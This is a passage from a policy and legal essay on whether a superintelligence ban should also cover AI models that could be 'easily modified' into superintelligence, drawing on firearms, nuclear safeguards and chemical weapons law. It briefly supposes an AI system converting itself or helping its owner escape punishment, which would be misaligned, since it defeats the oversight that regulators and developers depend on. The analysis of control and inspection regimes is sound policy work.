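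Kaplan also argues that self-improvement always runs into a limit. A programmer can cut a browser's page-loading time from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but can never make the page arrive before the user asks for it. The argument is correct, but we learn little from it about where the limit for AI lies. If that limit is far above human ability, a system could become superintelligent before it stops improving.

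The premise is only that the harm *may* be irreversible, so the dispute is about how likely such harm must be to justify a restriction. Suppose, for illustration, that restricting convertible systems costs society $10 billion a year and that an uncontrolled superintelligence would do $100 trillion of damage. The restriction is then worth its cost if it lowers the annual chance of that disaster by more than 1 in 10,000. Kaplan would presumably put the chance below that. The Los Angeles Times reported that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the Sanders-Casar bill in a personal capacity, considers an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path. No experiment so far can show a legislature which of them is closer to the truth.

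On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published a statement criticising it by its president, Daniel Castro (ITIF, 2026). He called many of the most dire risks "speculative" and objected to a sweeping ban "based largely on predictions about what AI might become". He was attacking the ban as a whole and did not discuss the words about easy modification, but of everything in the summary, his point applies most strongly to them. A legislature already has to predict what a superintelligence would do before banning a finished one, and banning a convertible system also requires it to predict that somebody could make the system superintelligent, and how quickly.

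All preventive laws rest on predictions, but so does waiting for certainty, which assumes that the danger is small or far off. The usual reply to Castro is that a legislature can lift a mistaken restriction next year but cannot undo an extinction. That reply is good but incomplete, because a restriction can also do permanent harm, for example if people die while it delays a cancer drug by a year.

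### Whether an authority has to stop a conversion to prevent it

The third premise is too strong. Police rarely interrupt burglaries, yet the threat of prison prevents many of them. A ban on superintelligence could work the same way if the people able to build it expected to be caught and punished.

Deterrence would probably work on most companies, because their managers have a lot to lose. It would work less well on a foreign intelligence service with stolen weights, or on an AI system that converts itself. It also assumes that the state can still punish someone afterwards, which the second premise puts in doubt. The courts might be unable to punish a group that controlled a superintelligence, and they might no longer exist if nobody controlled it. Deterrence would make attempts rarer, but the authority would still have to be able to stop the remaining ones.

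In Britain, no authority could meet the timing condition today. Browne notes that the country's AI Security Institute does research and evaluates companies' models only if they volunteer them. Even if the institute discovered a conversion on the day it began, it would still have to persuade ministers to find some other law to stop it. Intervening could therefore easily take longer than a laboratory is likely to need to complete the conversion.

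The condition also fails abroad. Castro argues that China will not stop developing advanced AI just because the United States does, and that a ban would give China a strategic advantage. An American authority cannot cut the power to a data centre in another country, so treating American models as superintelligent would not prevent conversions there. The sponsors answer that their bill would make international agreements against superintelligence a goal of American policy. Browne thinks governments could accept such an agreement because no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. Both answers depend on diplomacy that has yet to produce an agreement, so for now the argument applies only to systems within the authority's reach.

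Whether the fourth premise is true depends on how the law defines a convertible system. If the law counts any system that is cheap to convert, the premise is false for some of them, such as a model that would need a year of learning in public view. If the law counts only systems that someone could convert before the authority could stop it, the premise is true by definition, but it is disputable whether any real system fits. No laboratory has demonstrated such a conversion. A commenter on a 2025 essay about AGI bans (*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*) gave a smaller example that lends the premise some support. He recalled that about four months after OpenAI announced o1-preview, a model trained to work through problems step by step before answering, university researchers could add a similar ability to an existing model for less than $5,000. The gain was real, but the resulting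 model was far from superintelligent.

### How many models the rule would cover

Kaplan's main legal objection to the international treaty proposed by the campaigner Andrea Miotti is that no test separates present AI systems from superintelligent ones. He argues that because nobody can tell which systems might lead to superintelligence, an effective ban would have to stop all related research and take every frontier system off the market.

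This objection is more serious for convertible systems than for finished ones. People who used a system that greatly exceeds humans at nearly everything would notice fairly soon. A convertible system looks like any other good model, so the authority has to estimate what it could become. If two of 40 frontier models were convertible, an assessment that flags 90 per cent of convertible models and 20 per cent of the rest would flag, on average, 1.8 convertible models and 7.6 harmless ones. About four in five of the flagged models would be false alarms. A stricter assessment might flag only 2 per cent of the harmless models, but if it caught only half of the convertible ones, the authority would miss one of the two.

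How much false positives matter depends on what happens to a flagged model. Eight unnecessary inspections a year are a small burden if they help find a system that could end up beyond control, but it would be indefensible to take eight harmless products off the market and prosecute the people who made them.

A convertibility clause could also extend a ban on superintelligence to human-level AI, because a system that matches human engineers at AI research might be able to carry out the conversion itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would halt AI development before AGI for roughly this reason.

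Whether a human-level system is convertible depends partly on how much of the remaining research has to be done in sequence. Suppose the research needed to reach superintelligence would take people a total of 2,000 working years. A company running 100,000 copies of a human-level model could in theory finish it in 2,000 ÷ 100,000 of a year, or about a week. But some experiments have to happen one after another, and extra copies don't shorten those. If they take 18 months, the company needs 18 months and a week, and even the slow authority in the invented country would have ample time to respond. A legislature that doesn't want to ban human-level AI outright could therefore ask how long these experiments would take. Only someone who knows the research well could answer, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies.

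According to Roll Call, Casar responded to the charge that the bill goes too far by saying it would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs. Tom's Guide also concluded that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. These replies address the broadest objection, that the bill would stop all AI, but they don't explain how a company could tell whether its next model would be prohibited. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said "a more measured approach is necessary", without specifying one.

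Even if only a few systems are convertible, the benefits at stake are considerable, because those systems would be among the most capable in the world and so among the most useful for research. Kaplan points out that a system able to design a deadly virus could also help to design the vaccine. He also notes that more than a million people die in road accidents every year, and he believes AI-driven vehicles could cut that number by 80 to 90 per cent. If he is right, each year of delay in adopting them would mean at least 800,000 avoidable deaths. A rule on convertible systems would probably not cause such a delay, because driving software does not need to be good at everything. But if scientists came to rely on a convertible model to develop drugs, a ban on possessing it would stop that work. A rule that let them keep using it on monitored servers, and forbade only retraining it without permission,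 would preserve most of the benefit.

### Vague terms and prison

A ban that relies on the word "easily" leaves researchers unsure whether they are committing a crime and gives prosecutors too much choice. If a dozen companies hold models that arguably fit the ban's wording, the government can charge whichever it dislikes.

The Sanders-Casar bill would protect some of those researchers, because its prison terms apply to reckless violations. In American criminal law, a reckless person is aware of a substantial risk and ignores it. A student who downloads a model with no idea that it is convertible would have a good defence.

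When the law also covers convertible systems, the requirement gives companies a reason to avoid finding out how close their models are to superintelligence. The engineers in the three-week laboratory had worked this out from smaller experiments, so they would be aware of the risk. A rival laboratory with an identical model and no such experiments could honestly say that it did not know. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by creating a separate duty to assess every model above a certain size and penalizing companies that fail to do so. This duty would also be much easier to state clearly, because a company knows whether it has carried out an assessment.

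### Hernandez's case for exact thresholds

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), the technology lawyer Katalina Hernandez criticises proposals that define banned systems by what they might do, such as a ban on "whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction". If only extinction can prove that a system is covered, nobody will be left to enforce the law. She argues that lawmakers should instead ban the features that make a catastrophe possible, so that the law applies before one happens.

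The pseudonymous writer TsviBT had asked why a fuzzy definition of AGI would be a problem when the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time. She replies that society can absorb the mistakes such definitions cause. If a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the result is tragic for a few people but civilisation survives. The threat of prison also makes people reluctant to come close to breaking ordinary criminal law. She expects an AGI ban to resemble the European Union's AI Act instead, which prohibits selling or using certain systems but not developing them, and is enforced mainly with fines after the fact. Companies would treat the fines as a business cost and follow the letter of the rules while building what the rules were meant to prevent. Multinationals already do this with tax, and by her rough estimate they get away with about 80 per cent of what the law meant to stop.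 An AGI ban that companies could avoid to that extent would be worthless.

Her remedy combines strict liability with exact thresholds. Strict liability makes someone answerable for breaking a rule whatever they intended and however careful they were. She points to European product liability, under which a manufacturer has to pay for harm from a defective product even after taking every possible precaution. Her model for the thresholds is nuclear arms control, which uses figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and missiles that carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. For AI she suggests, only as illustrations, a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. Unless such thresholds are worked out, she warns, policymakers will use whatever is easiest to measure, probably training computation,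 and company lawyers will find ways around it.

The two parts depend on each other. Strict liability for breaching a vague rule would punish people who could not have known they were breaking it, which would be especially unjust if the penalty were prison. Strict liability is much easier to defend when the rule is exact. But the nuclear comparison is looser than she suggests. Inspectors use the plutonium and uranium figures for planning, and possessing more than those quantities is not itself illegal. It is also not obvious how to measure "systematic deception" the way one weighs plutonium.

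One of Hernandez's readers doubted that most proposals define AGI by outcome, since those he had heard of limited chips or training computation. She conceded that her claim was probably too broad and said she had campaigners in mind. Another reader thought that a campaign slogan did not need the detail of a statute. She agreed, but said campaigners should have the detail ready when a lawmaker asks for it.

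A reader who had worked near national security doubted that exact rules would help. He cited the American ban on assault weapons, which listed models and features in detail, many of the features cosmetic, but left equally powerful hunting rifles legal. He proposed that the United States and China publish a long list of forbidden activities, add that any new route to superintelligence is also forbidden, and back the rule with military force. Hernandez answered that such a ban would fail because, whatever governments intend, companies will tell their lawyers to find a way around the written text.

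A lawyer in Tokyo offered Japan's tax authority as a counterexample. He wrote that it deliberately keeps its lines ambiguous and punishes companies that follow the text of the rules while defeating their purpose. It also publishes answers to companies' questions and generally stands by them, but doesn't consider them binding if someone exploits a loophole in bad faith. Hernandez was interested but doubted that the method would work on multinationals, which could move their most dangerous work to countries with looser rules. The method is also harder to use for a ban with long prison terms, because it relies on officials deciding case by case what counts as a violation. It may suit orders and fines much better, and an authority could use it to tell a company that its model has come too close to the line.

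Two other proposals accept that a rule will be too broad at first. One reader would start with a cautious definition and narrow it as knowledge improves, because waiting for a perfect one could use up the time available. Another would treat every system as AGI unless it is a "Verifiably Incapable System", such as one trained only on protein structures. A critic replied that by the same logic a glass of tap water would count as a nuclear weapon, since nobody has verified that it contains no nuclear material. Others pointed out that physicists can quickly rule out most objects because a bomb needs a minimum mass of certain materials. Nobody knows of an equivalent minimum for AGI, so the burden of proof would fall on nearly every general-purpose model.

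Exact figures can also be too broad. In a comment on the newsletter copy of Hernandez's *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a reader described a proposal to ban training any model with more than 10¹² weights, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training or an expected score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. OpenAI reported 86.4 per cent for GPT-4 in 2023, so the last limit would rule out even models that are now several generations old. The reader admitted that the limits might be too strict, but argued for erring on the side of caution. He said they might also be too loose if better methods one day let someone train a superintelligence on a desktop computer.

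Hernandez's argument supports acting before harm occurs, and so supports the fifth argument for a deeming rule, but it is also a strong reason not to use the word "easily" in that rule. Her thresholds would not automatically cover convertible systems. A model could be just under every limit and still be three weeks from superintelligence, so at least one threshold would have to be based on how capable a system could become with a stated amount of further work.

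### The regress objection

If the law treats a system as superintelligent because it could be converted into a superintelligence, the same reasoning could cover any system that could be converted into that one, and so on back to an empty computer. Some ways of writing the rule do have this effect. Let *d*(*s*) be the lowest cost of turning a system *s* into an actual superintelligence, and suppose the rule covers every system with *d*(*s*) of at most $20 million. If covered systems then count as superintelligences when the rule is applied again, a second round covers every system within $40 million and a third covers every system within $60 million, provided that the owner can split the work into steps. If a superintelligence costs $5 billion to build from nothing, 250 rounds cover every system, including the empty computer.

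To stop this regress, the law has to measure the work needed to convert a system into an actual superintelligence, not into one that only counts as superintelligent. A model that would take $30 million to convert is then outside the rule, even though $10 million of work would bring it inside. The American definitions already do this, perhaps by luck. The Sanders-Casar summary refers to a system that someone can easily modify to exhibit certain *capabilities*, so a system that could only be turned into a convertible one would not qualify. If it had instead said "can easily be modified to become artificial superintelligence", the definition would refer to itself and start the regress.

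Any figure for the fixed budget, whether $20 million or another, may seem arbitrary, but there is a principled reason to set the time limit equal to the authority's response time. In the invented country, the authority needs at most 100 days to respond. If the quickest way to convert a model takes 130 days, inspectors will find the work by day 90 and the authority will stop it by day 100, which is 30 days before it would be finished. The model becomes convertible during the work, but nobody needed to restrict it beforehand. Premise 4 is therefore false for such a system, and the argument gives no reason to cover it. A faster authority would justify a shorter time limit and so a narrower rule.

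Limits on money and skill have no such natural cutoff. A $20 million budget limit would exclude a conversion that costs $500 million and takes 30 days, even though the authority would be too slow to stop it. Very few organisations could afford such a conversion, so the authority could watch them closely, or a legislature could set a higher limit for the largest companies.

### The same penalty or earlier control

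If the premises are true, the authority needs power over a convertible system before the conversion starts. It could get that power by requiring a licence, monitoring the computers, holding the weights or forbidding further training without permission. But none of the premises is about blame, so the argument doesn't show that a person who owns such a system deserves the same punishment as one who has built a superintelligence.

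Punishing a company equally for holding a convertible model and for converting it would also weaken the ban. According to the sponsors' summary, a company that violates the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to its business. If holding a convertible model carries that penalty, the company loses nothing more by converting it, and a superintelligence might help it escape punishment. A lighter penalty for holding the model gives the owner a reason not to convert it. It also makes owners more willing to report their models, which shortens the detection time.

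The remedies should differ as well. Under the summary's proposal, the new federal department would supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence. A deeming rule would extend this to convertible models, including the many models flagged by mistake. Destroying a harmless model wastes everything its owner spent on training it. Supervising it costs far less, and the authority can end the supervision once it has better evidence.

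Treating a convertible system as superintelligent is more tempting when conversion would take only minutes, because no inspector could arrive in time. The authority may then have to take the weights from the owner, but it can do that without sending anyone to prison.

Severe punishment becomes appropriate when someone deliberately defeats the controls. An owner who learns that her model is convertible and then moves it to a hidden data centre has done something much worse than owning it. An engineer who starts the 21-day run, knowing that it will make the model superintelligent, has done something worse still. The full penalty would be fair even if inspectors stopped her on day 20, because only their timing kept her from finishing.

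## Conversion rules in firearms, nuclear and chemical weapons law

American gun law, nuclear law and the Chemical Weapons Convention all cover things that are not yet weapons but could become them. Gun law often treats such things as finished weapons. Nuclear law lets states keep them if they accept inspections, and the chemical treaty classifies them by their intended use. People drafting a rule on convertible AI systems can borrow from each, but all three rely on physical facts that may have no equivalent in AI.

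### Guns that someone could readily finish

The National Firearms Act defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires automatically, is designed to do so, or "can be readily restored" to do so. A set of parts made for converting an ordinary gun into a machine gun also counts as one. Federal law bars private citizens from owning almost any machine gun made since 1986, and violators face up to ten years in prison. Owning a disabled machine gun that a gunsmith could readily repair therefore carries the same maximum sentence as owning a working one.

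The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers guns in general, and its definition of a firearm includes any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile with an explosive. The act doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires dealers and manufacturers to have a licence, keep records, run background checks and make sure each gun has a serial number.

Neither act says how long a ready conversion can take, so judges have decided case by case. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), a federal appeals court held that a machine gun was readily restorable even though restoring it would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. Another court reached the same conclusion in *United States v. One TRW, Model M14* (2006), where the work would take up to six hours. But in *United States v. Seven Miscellaneous Firearms* (1980), a judge ruled that the weapons were not readily restorable because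 the work needed a master gunsmith and $65,000 worth of equipment.

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces both acts, wrote its own definition of "readily" in 2022. It covers any process that is fairly efficient, quick and easy. Officials consider how much time, expertise, equipment and money the work requires, how difficult it is, whether any missing parts are easy to get, how much of the object has to change, and whether the work would damage or destroy it. The rule sets no limit for any of these eight factors and gives no method for weighing them against each other.

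ATF wrote the rule because companies had begun selling kits of gun parts without serial numbers or background checks, claiming that a kit is not yet a firearm. Police asked the government to trace about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). In that case, kit makers and gun owners challenged the rule, arguing that the 1968 act never covers a kit, however complete. The Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two.

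The majority opinion's main example was a pistol kit sold under the name "Buy Build Shoot". In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit built a working gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the opinion, considered first whether the kit was a "weapon" and then whether it was readily convertible. On the first point, he reasoned that people often use the name of a man-made object for an unfinished one if its purpose is obvious, as when someone calls a flat-packed IKEA table a table even though it still needs hours of assembly.

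On the second point, Gorsuch compared the pistol kit with starter guns, which Congress had expressly included in the act. Starter guns fire blanks at races and usually have a blocked barrel. In *United States v. Mullins* (2006), an appeals court found that a person with no specialised knowledge could convert one to fire bullets in less than an hour. The kit needed no more time, effort, expertise or equipment than that, so it qualified too.

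The Court had to decide only whether the act covers any kits, so it did not make an hour the legal limit. Gorsuch accepted that at some point a kit is too incomplete or too awkward to assemble for the act to cover it. He left later courts to find that point, and compared the problem to deciding when a shrinking heap of sand stops being a heap. He also left open whether ATF may take account of the tools, templates and instructions that come with an unfinished part. He saw nothing in his reasoning that would let ATF classify part of an AR-15, a very common rifle, as a machine gun because someone could convert it.

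Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but worried that honest sellers might not know which kits the rule covers. The licensing and serial-number offences, he noted, require prosecutors to prove that the seller knew the conduct was illegal. The background-check offence generally requires proof only that the seller knew the facts, and Kavanaugh thought that some defendants charged with it could complain of a lack of fair notice. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that a manufacturer in doubt can submit its product to ATF for classification.

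A different challenge succeeded in August 2026. Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that the rule was unconstitutionally vague and violated the Second Amendment right to bear arms, as Clements (2026) reported in *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era 'ghost gun' restrictions*. He objected that ATF alone decides when "a hunk of metal or plastic" has become a regulated part. His order protects only the company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026), and the government could appeal. ATF was already conducting a legal review of the rule, and said in its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, updated in May 2026, that it would publish a proposal if it decided on changes. The 1968 act stays in force whatever happens to the rule.

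### What a superintelligence ban could take from gun law

American courts have enforced "readily" for decades, at least in clear cases, which gives some support to the words "can easily be modified" in S. 2938 and the Sanders-Casar summary. But O'Connor's ruling shows how vulnerable such words are. His reasoning about vagueness might apply to an AI model, though his Second Amendment reasoning wouldn't. The vagueness argument would be stronger against a rule on convertible models, because nobody can recognize a nearly finished superintelligence the way gunsmiths can recognize a finished frame.

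Drafters could reduce the problem by naming a reference example, as firearms law does with the starter gun. An AI law could specify a conversion, such as 21 days of training on 1,000 chips by a team of 12 engineers, and cover any model that would need no more than that. Judges could compare new cases with it, though it would not settle every combination of time, money and skill. A classification service like ATF's would also help. A company unsure whether the law covered its next model could submit the model before finishing it, and a company that chose not to ask would find it harder to plead ignorance later.

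Gun law works partly because an official can test a kit by building it and then lock up the resulting pistol. Nobody could safely test a convertible AI model by converting it, because a successful test would create a superintelligent system.

Gun law also excludes most objects before the question of conversion arises. A nail gun powered by explosive charges fires a projectile, but the 1968 act doesn't cover it because it is a tool, not a weapon. ATF's rule excludes raw castings and unmachined blocks of metal because they are not yet clearly identifiable as gun parts. General-purpose AI models can't be excluded early in the same way, because a company may use much the same text, chips and code to train one model to answer customers' questions and another as a step towards superintelligence. The Court could infer what the "Buy Build Shoot" kit was for from its name, but a file of weights has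 no comparable evidence of purpose.

The rule on machine-gun conversion parts may be more useful. A scaffold or a set of training instructions that made a widely available model superintelligent would be like a conversion kit. A legislature could restrict the scaffold or instructions instead of every model they work on, provided the law dealt with the free-speech problem of banning instructions.

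### Nuclear material and the time to convert it

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to manufacture or acquire them, and in return they keep the right to use nuclear energy. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes access to nuclear power as compensation for giving up the bomb. As a result, many countries lawfully hold material that could be made into a weapon, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that nobody is doing so.

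Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and bomb designers usually want about 90 per cent. Plutonium, the other main bomb material, forms inside reactors as they run.

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The figure allows for losses during manufacture, so it is not the minimum mass a bomb needs. The glossary defines conversion time as the time needed to turn a given material into the metal components of a bomb. This is narrower than conversion time for an AI system because it excludes transporting the material and assembling the device.

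The IAEA's 2001 edition also gave target times for detecting diversion, the removal of material from peaceful use. The table combines these targets with the quantities and conversion times, which are the same in both editions.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection target (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
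| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are based on a worst case in which the state's factories already exist, its engineers have rehearsed the conversion with substitute materials, and every other part of the bomb is ready. Inspectors used these times to plan their visits. They checked plutonium metal about 12 times a year and low-enriched uranium about once, because a state would need much longer to make a bomb from the uranium. The IAEA allowed longer intervals between inspections in countries where it had concluded that nothing was hidden, and it now writes a separate inspection plan for each state.

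For the most dangerous materials, the monthly target was too slow to guarantee detection in time. A state that removed plutonium metal just after an inspection could have finished components about three weeks before the next one. If it began on a random day and needed ten days, an inspector would arrive during the work only a third of the time. Cameras and seals could narrow this gap, and the risk of being discovered soon afterwards may deter a government that would face sanctions. But visits alone do not meet the timing condition for a ban on finished weapons, even in the best-known system of timely detection. The system's figures began as a compromise. An advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

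Nuclear safeguards do not apply to mining or ore processing, and the full procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. Without this starting point, the rules for bomb material would extend back through each earlier step to every uranium mine. Safeguards can end once someone has used the material up, diluted it beyond use or made it "practicably irrecoverable".

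### Breakout time and the 2015 Iran agreement

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Engineers can calculate it because they know how much effort each step of enrichment takes. They measure that effort in separative work units (SWU). If uranium-235 makes up a fraction *x* of some uranium, each kilogram has the value

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)).

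Engineers calculate the work by multiplying each quantity of uranium by its value, adding the results for the product and the waste, and subtracting the result for the starting material. If the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, making one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 193 separative work units (SWU) from natural uranium, 69 from uranium at 3.67 per cent, 18 from uranium at 20 per cent, and about 4.5 from uranium at 60 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the work is therefore done by the time uranium reaches 3.67 per cent.

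Iran and six world powers used this arithmetic in their 2015 agreement. It set legal limits on machines and material, not on breakout time itself, so that by American officials' estimates Iran's breakout time would rise from two or three months to at least a year. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 first-generation centrifuges. For 15 years, it could not enrich beyond 3.67 per cent or keep more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas that centrifuges process, an amount containing about 203 kilograms of uranium.

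A rough calculation gives almost the same figure as the officials'. A significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. The permitted stock would yield only about 27 per cent of that, so Iran would have to make the rest from natural uranium, and producing the full amount would take about 4,400 separative work units (SWU). If each centrifuge does 0.9 SWU a year, the 5,060 centrifuges together do about 4,550 SWU, so Iran would need a little under 12 months. With an unlimited stock of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, the same machines would take about five months, so the cap on the stock accounts for more than half of the delay.

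The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. By 2024 American officials put Iran's breakout time at a week or two. Breakout time covers only producing the material for a weapon, so Iran would still have needed longer to build a device.

### Why a state that could build a bomb quickly is not treated as having one

Iran was not legally a nuclear-armed state even when its breakout time was a week. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids manufacturing or acquiring a nuclear weapon, but does not mention the ability to make one. When the US Senate considered the treaty in 1968, William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, explained that building a prototype bomb, even an unfinished one, would breach it, but enriching uranium or stockpiling material for a peaceful programme would not. Japan keeps more than eight tonnes of separated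 plutonium on its own territory, over 1,000 significant quantities, and remains a member in good standing.

If the treaty had treated states capable of building a bomb as nuclear-armed, Japan and several other industrial countries would have been in breach and unlikely to join. A state already in breach would also have had little reason to admit inspectors or to go no further towards a bomb. Inspectors would have had to decide how quickly a state must be able to build a bomb to count as nuclear-armed, even though an honest civilian programme and a secret military one may hold the same material. When the IAEA plans inspections, it maps the technically possible routes to a bomb without judging whether the government wants one.

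Governments may act on a short breakout time, legally or not, even when the treaty does not penalize it. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites to stop the country from building a weapon, without claiming that it already had one.

### Weighing uranium and copying weights

An AI authority could adopt much of the nuclear method. It could group models by estimated conversion time and inspect the fastest group most often. It could assume, as the IAEA does, that the developer has already written the software, gathered the data and rehearsed on smaller models. That assumption would have been correct for the three-week laboratory. The authority could also lengthen conversion time, as the Iran agreement did, by limiting a laboratory's resources. If the three-week laboratory could use only 100 of its 1,000 chips, and training slowed in proportion, its conversion time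 would rise from 21 days to 210.

Nuclear accounting would be harder to transfer to AI. Nuclear inspectors compare what a plant received with what it shipped and what remains, and investigate any missing material. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives a target of a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion where inspectors wanted high confidence and 20 per cent where they accepted low confidence, with false alarms no more than 5 per cent of the time. The method works because stolen plutonium is missing from the plant, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Deleting a model in front of an inspector also does not make it irrecoverable, because there may be a copy elsewhere.

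A bigger difficulty is that nobody has an equivalent of the enrichment formula for AI. When a model can answer 90 per cent of the questions on a test, its developers have not necessarily done 90 per cent of the work of building a superintelligence, and researchers cannot say what steps remain. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, knowing that the edge is getting closer but not where it is. He takes this as a reason to stop early, and it is also a reason to distrust any official table of AI conversion times. One new training method could immediately make such a table wrong, whereas the IAEA's conversion times did not change between 2001 and 2022.

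Scher also points out that governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies develop most AI. A national authority can license a company or seize its computers far more easily than the IAEA can compel a state. Like uranium, AI training chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and Scher's treaty plan relies heavily on them. But chips are only the means of conversion, and an inspector who knows where every chip is still won't know how many a given model would need to become superintelligent.

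### Chemicals and what people intend to do with them

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, defines a weapon much more broadly. Article II counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack. Even then, the types and quantities have to be consistent with that purpose. A precursor is any chemical that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical, whatever the method.

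Without the test of purpose, this definition would outlaw much of the chemical industry. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient in some inks and dyes, but it can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction. A printing company can store it legally, but an army that stores it to make mustard gas has chemical weapons, even if it has never made any of the gas.

In 2014, as part of Syria's disarmament, an American ship, the Cape Ray, neutralised about 600 tonnes of the country's most dangerous chemicals. Only about 20 tonnes was finished mustard gas. The rest was DF, a precursor of the nerve agent sarin. The DF had to be destroyed too because Syria had held it for weapons.

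The convention also has three lists, called schedules, which determine how closely the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons monitors a chemical. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and a few precursors like DF that are one production stage from a finished agent and have almost no peaceful use. A country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol and other precursors with some commercial uses, and countries must declare any site that makes, processes or consumes more than a tonne of one of these precursors a year. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosphorus trichloride, and countries must declare sites that make more than 30 tonnes of one a year.

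The schedules determine which chemicals are monitored, but a chemical can be illegal without being listed. No schedule listed the Novichok nerve agent that Russian agents used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but it was still a chemical weapon because of what they used it for. The member states added the Novichok family to Schedule 1 in 2019. The schedules can therefore lag behind the science without leaving a gap in the ban. A list of AI precursors could work the same way, alongside a general prohibition.

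A broad definition based on purpose can cover too much when prosecutors apply it to individuals. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Justice Department had prosecuted a woman under the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention for spreading irritant chemicals on the car, letterbox and door handle of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover such a crime, although its wording seemed to cover it.

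Purpose is a weaker test for AI, because a superintelligence may be dangerous whatever its developer intended. The engineers in the three-week laboratory may sincerely want to cure diseases. An AI system may convert itself without any person intending it, leaving a court no owner's purpose to examine. A rule based on purpose alone would also reward a company for not writing down its plans.

The requirement about types and quantities is more promising, since officials can check it against records. Suppose a company tells the authority that it keeps a convertible model only to answer customers' questions, which takes 200 chips. If it has also reserved 1,000 chips for the next three weeks and collected training problems in advanced AI research, its resources don't match its stated purpose. An inspector could act on that discrepancy without proving intent. The one-tonne allowance could also have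 a counterpart, if the authority let a few closely watched facilities study models that nobody else may hold.

### Where full equivalence is justified

Machine-gun law is the strongest precedent for treating a convertible system the same as a finished one. It punishes possession of a readily restorable weapon whether or not the owner planned to restore it. That is defensible because the repair is well understood and a disabled machine gun has few uses that a harmless replica could not serve. An AI model would be in a similar position if it lacked only a scaffold that someone had published and shown to work, but most models that are close to superintelligence do not meet that condition.

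The Gun Control Act is a weaker precedent for a ban than its wording suggests. It puts an unfinished pistol in the same legal category as a finished one, but the main consequences are licensing, record-keeping and background checks. A legislature could likewise classify a convertible model as a superintelligence for registration and inspection without making it a crime to own one.

The chemical treaty supports treating something convertible as already converted when there is good evidence of a prohibited purpose. If the three-week laboratory had booked its chips and scheduled the run that would take its model over the threshold, the authority could reasonably treat the model as part of an illegal project and order its destruction. If its engineers only knew that the run was possible, nuclear law would be the better guide. It supports inspection, limits on resources and a duty to report, and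 it has kept many states that could build a bomb from building one, without treating them as if they had one.

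## How much a finished model can be improved

To draw up a table of conversion times for AI, like the IAEA's for uranium and plutonium, an authority would have to know how much developers can improve a model after pre-training. Researchers have measured the gains from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, better scaffolds, more computation per task and using models in AI research, but usually on one kind of task at a time.

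### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a maths test may represent more progress than ten extra points on a test of general knowledge. To put such gains on one scale, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much more pre-training would have raised the score by the same amount. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain:

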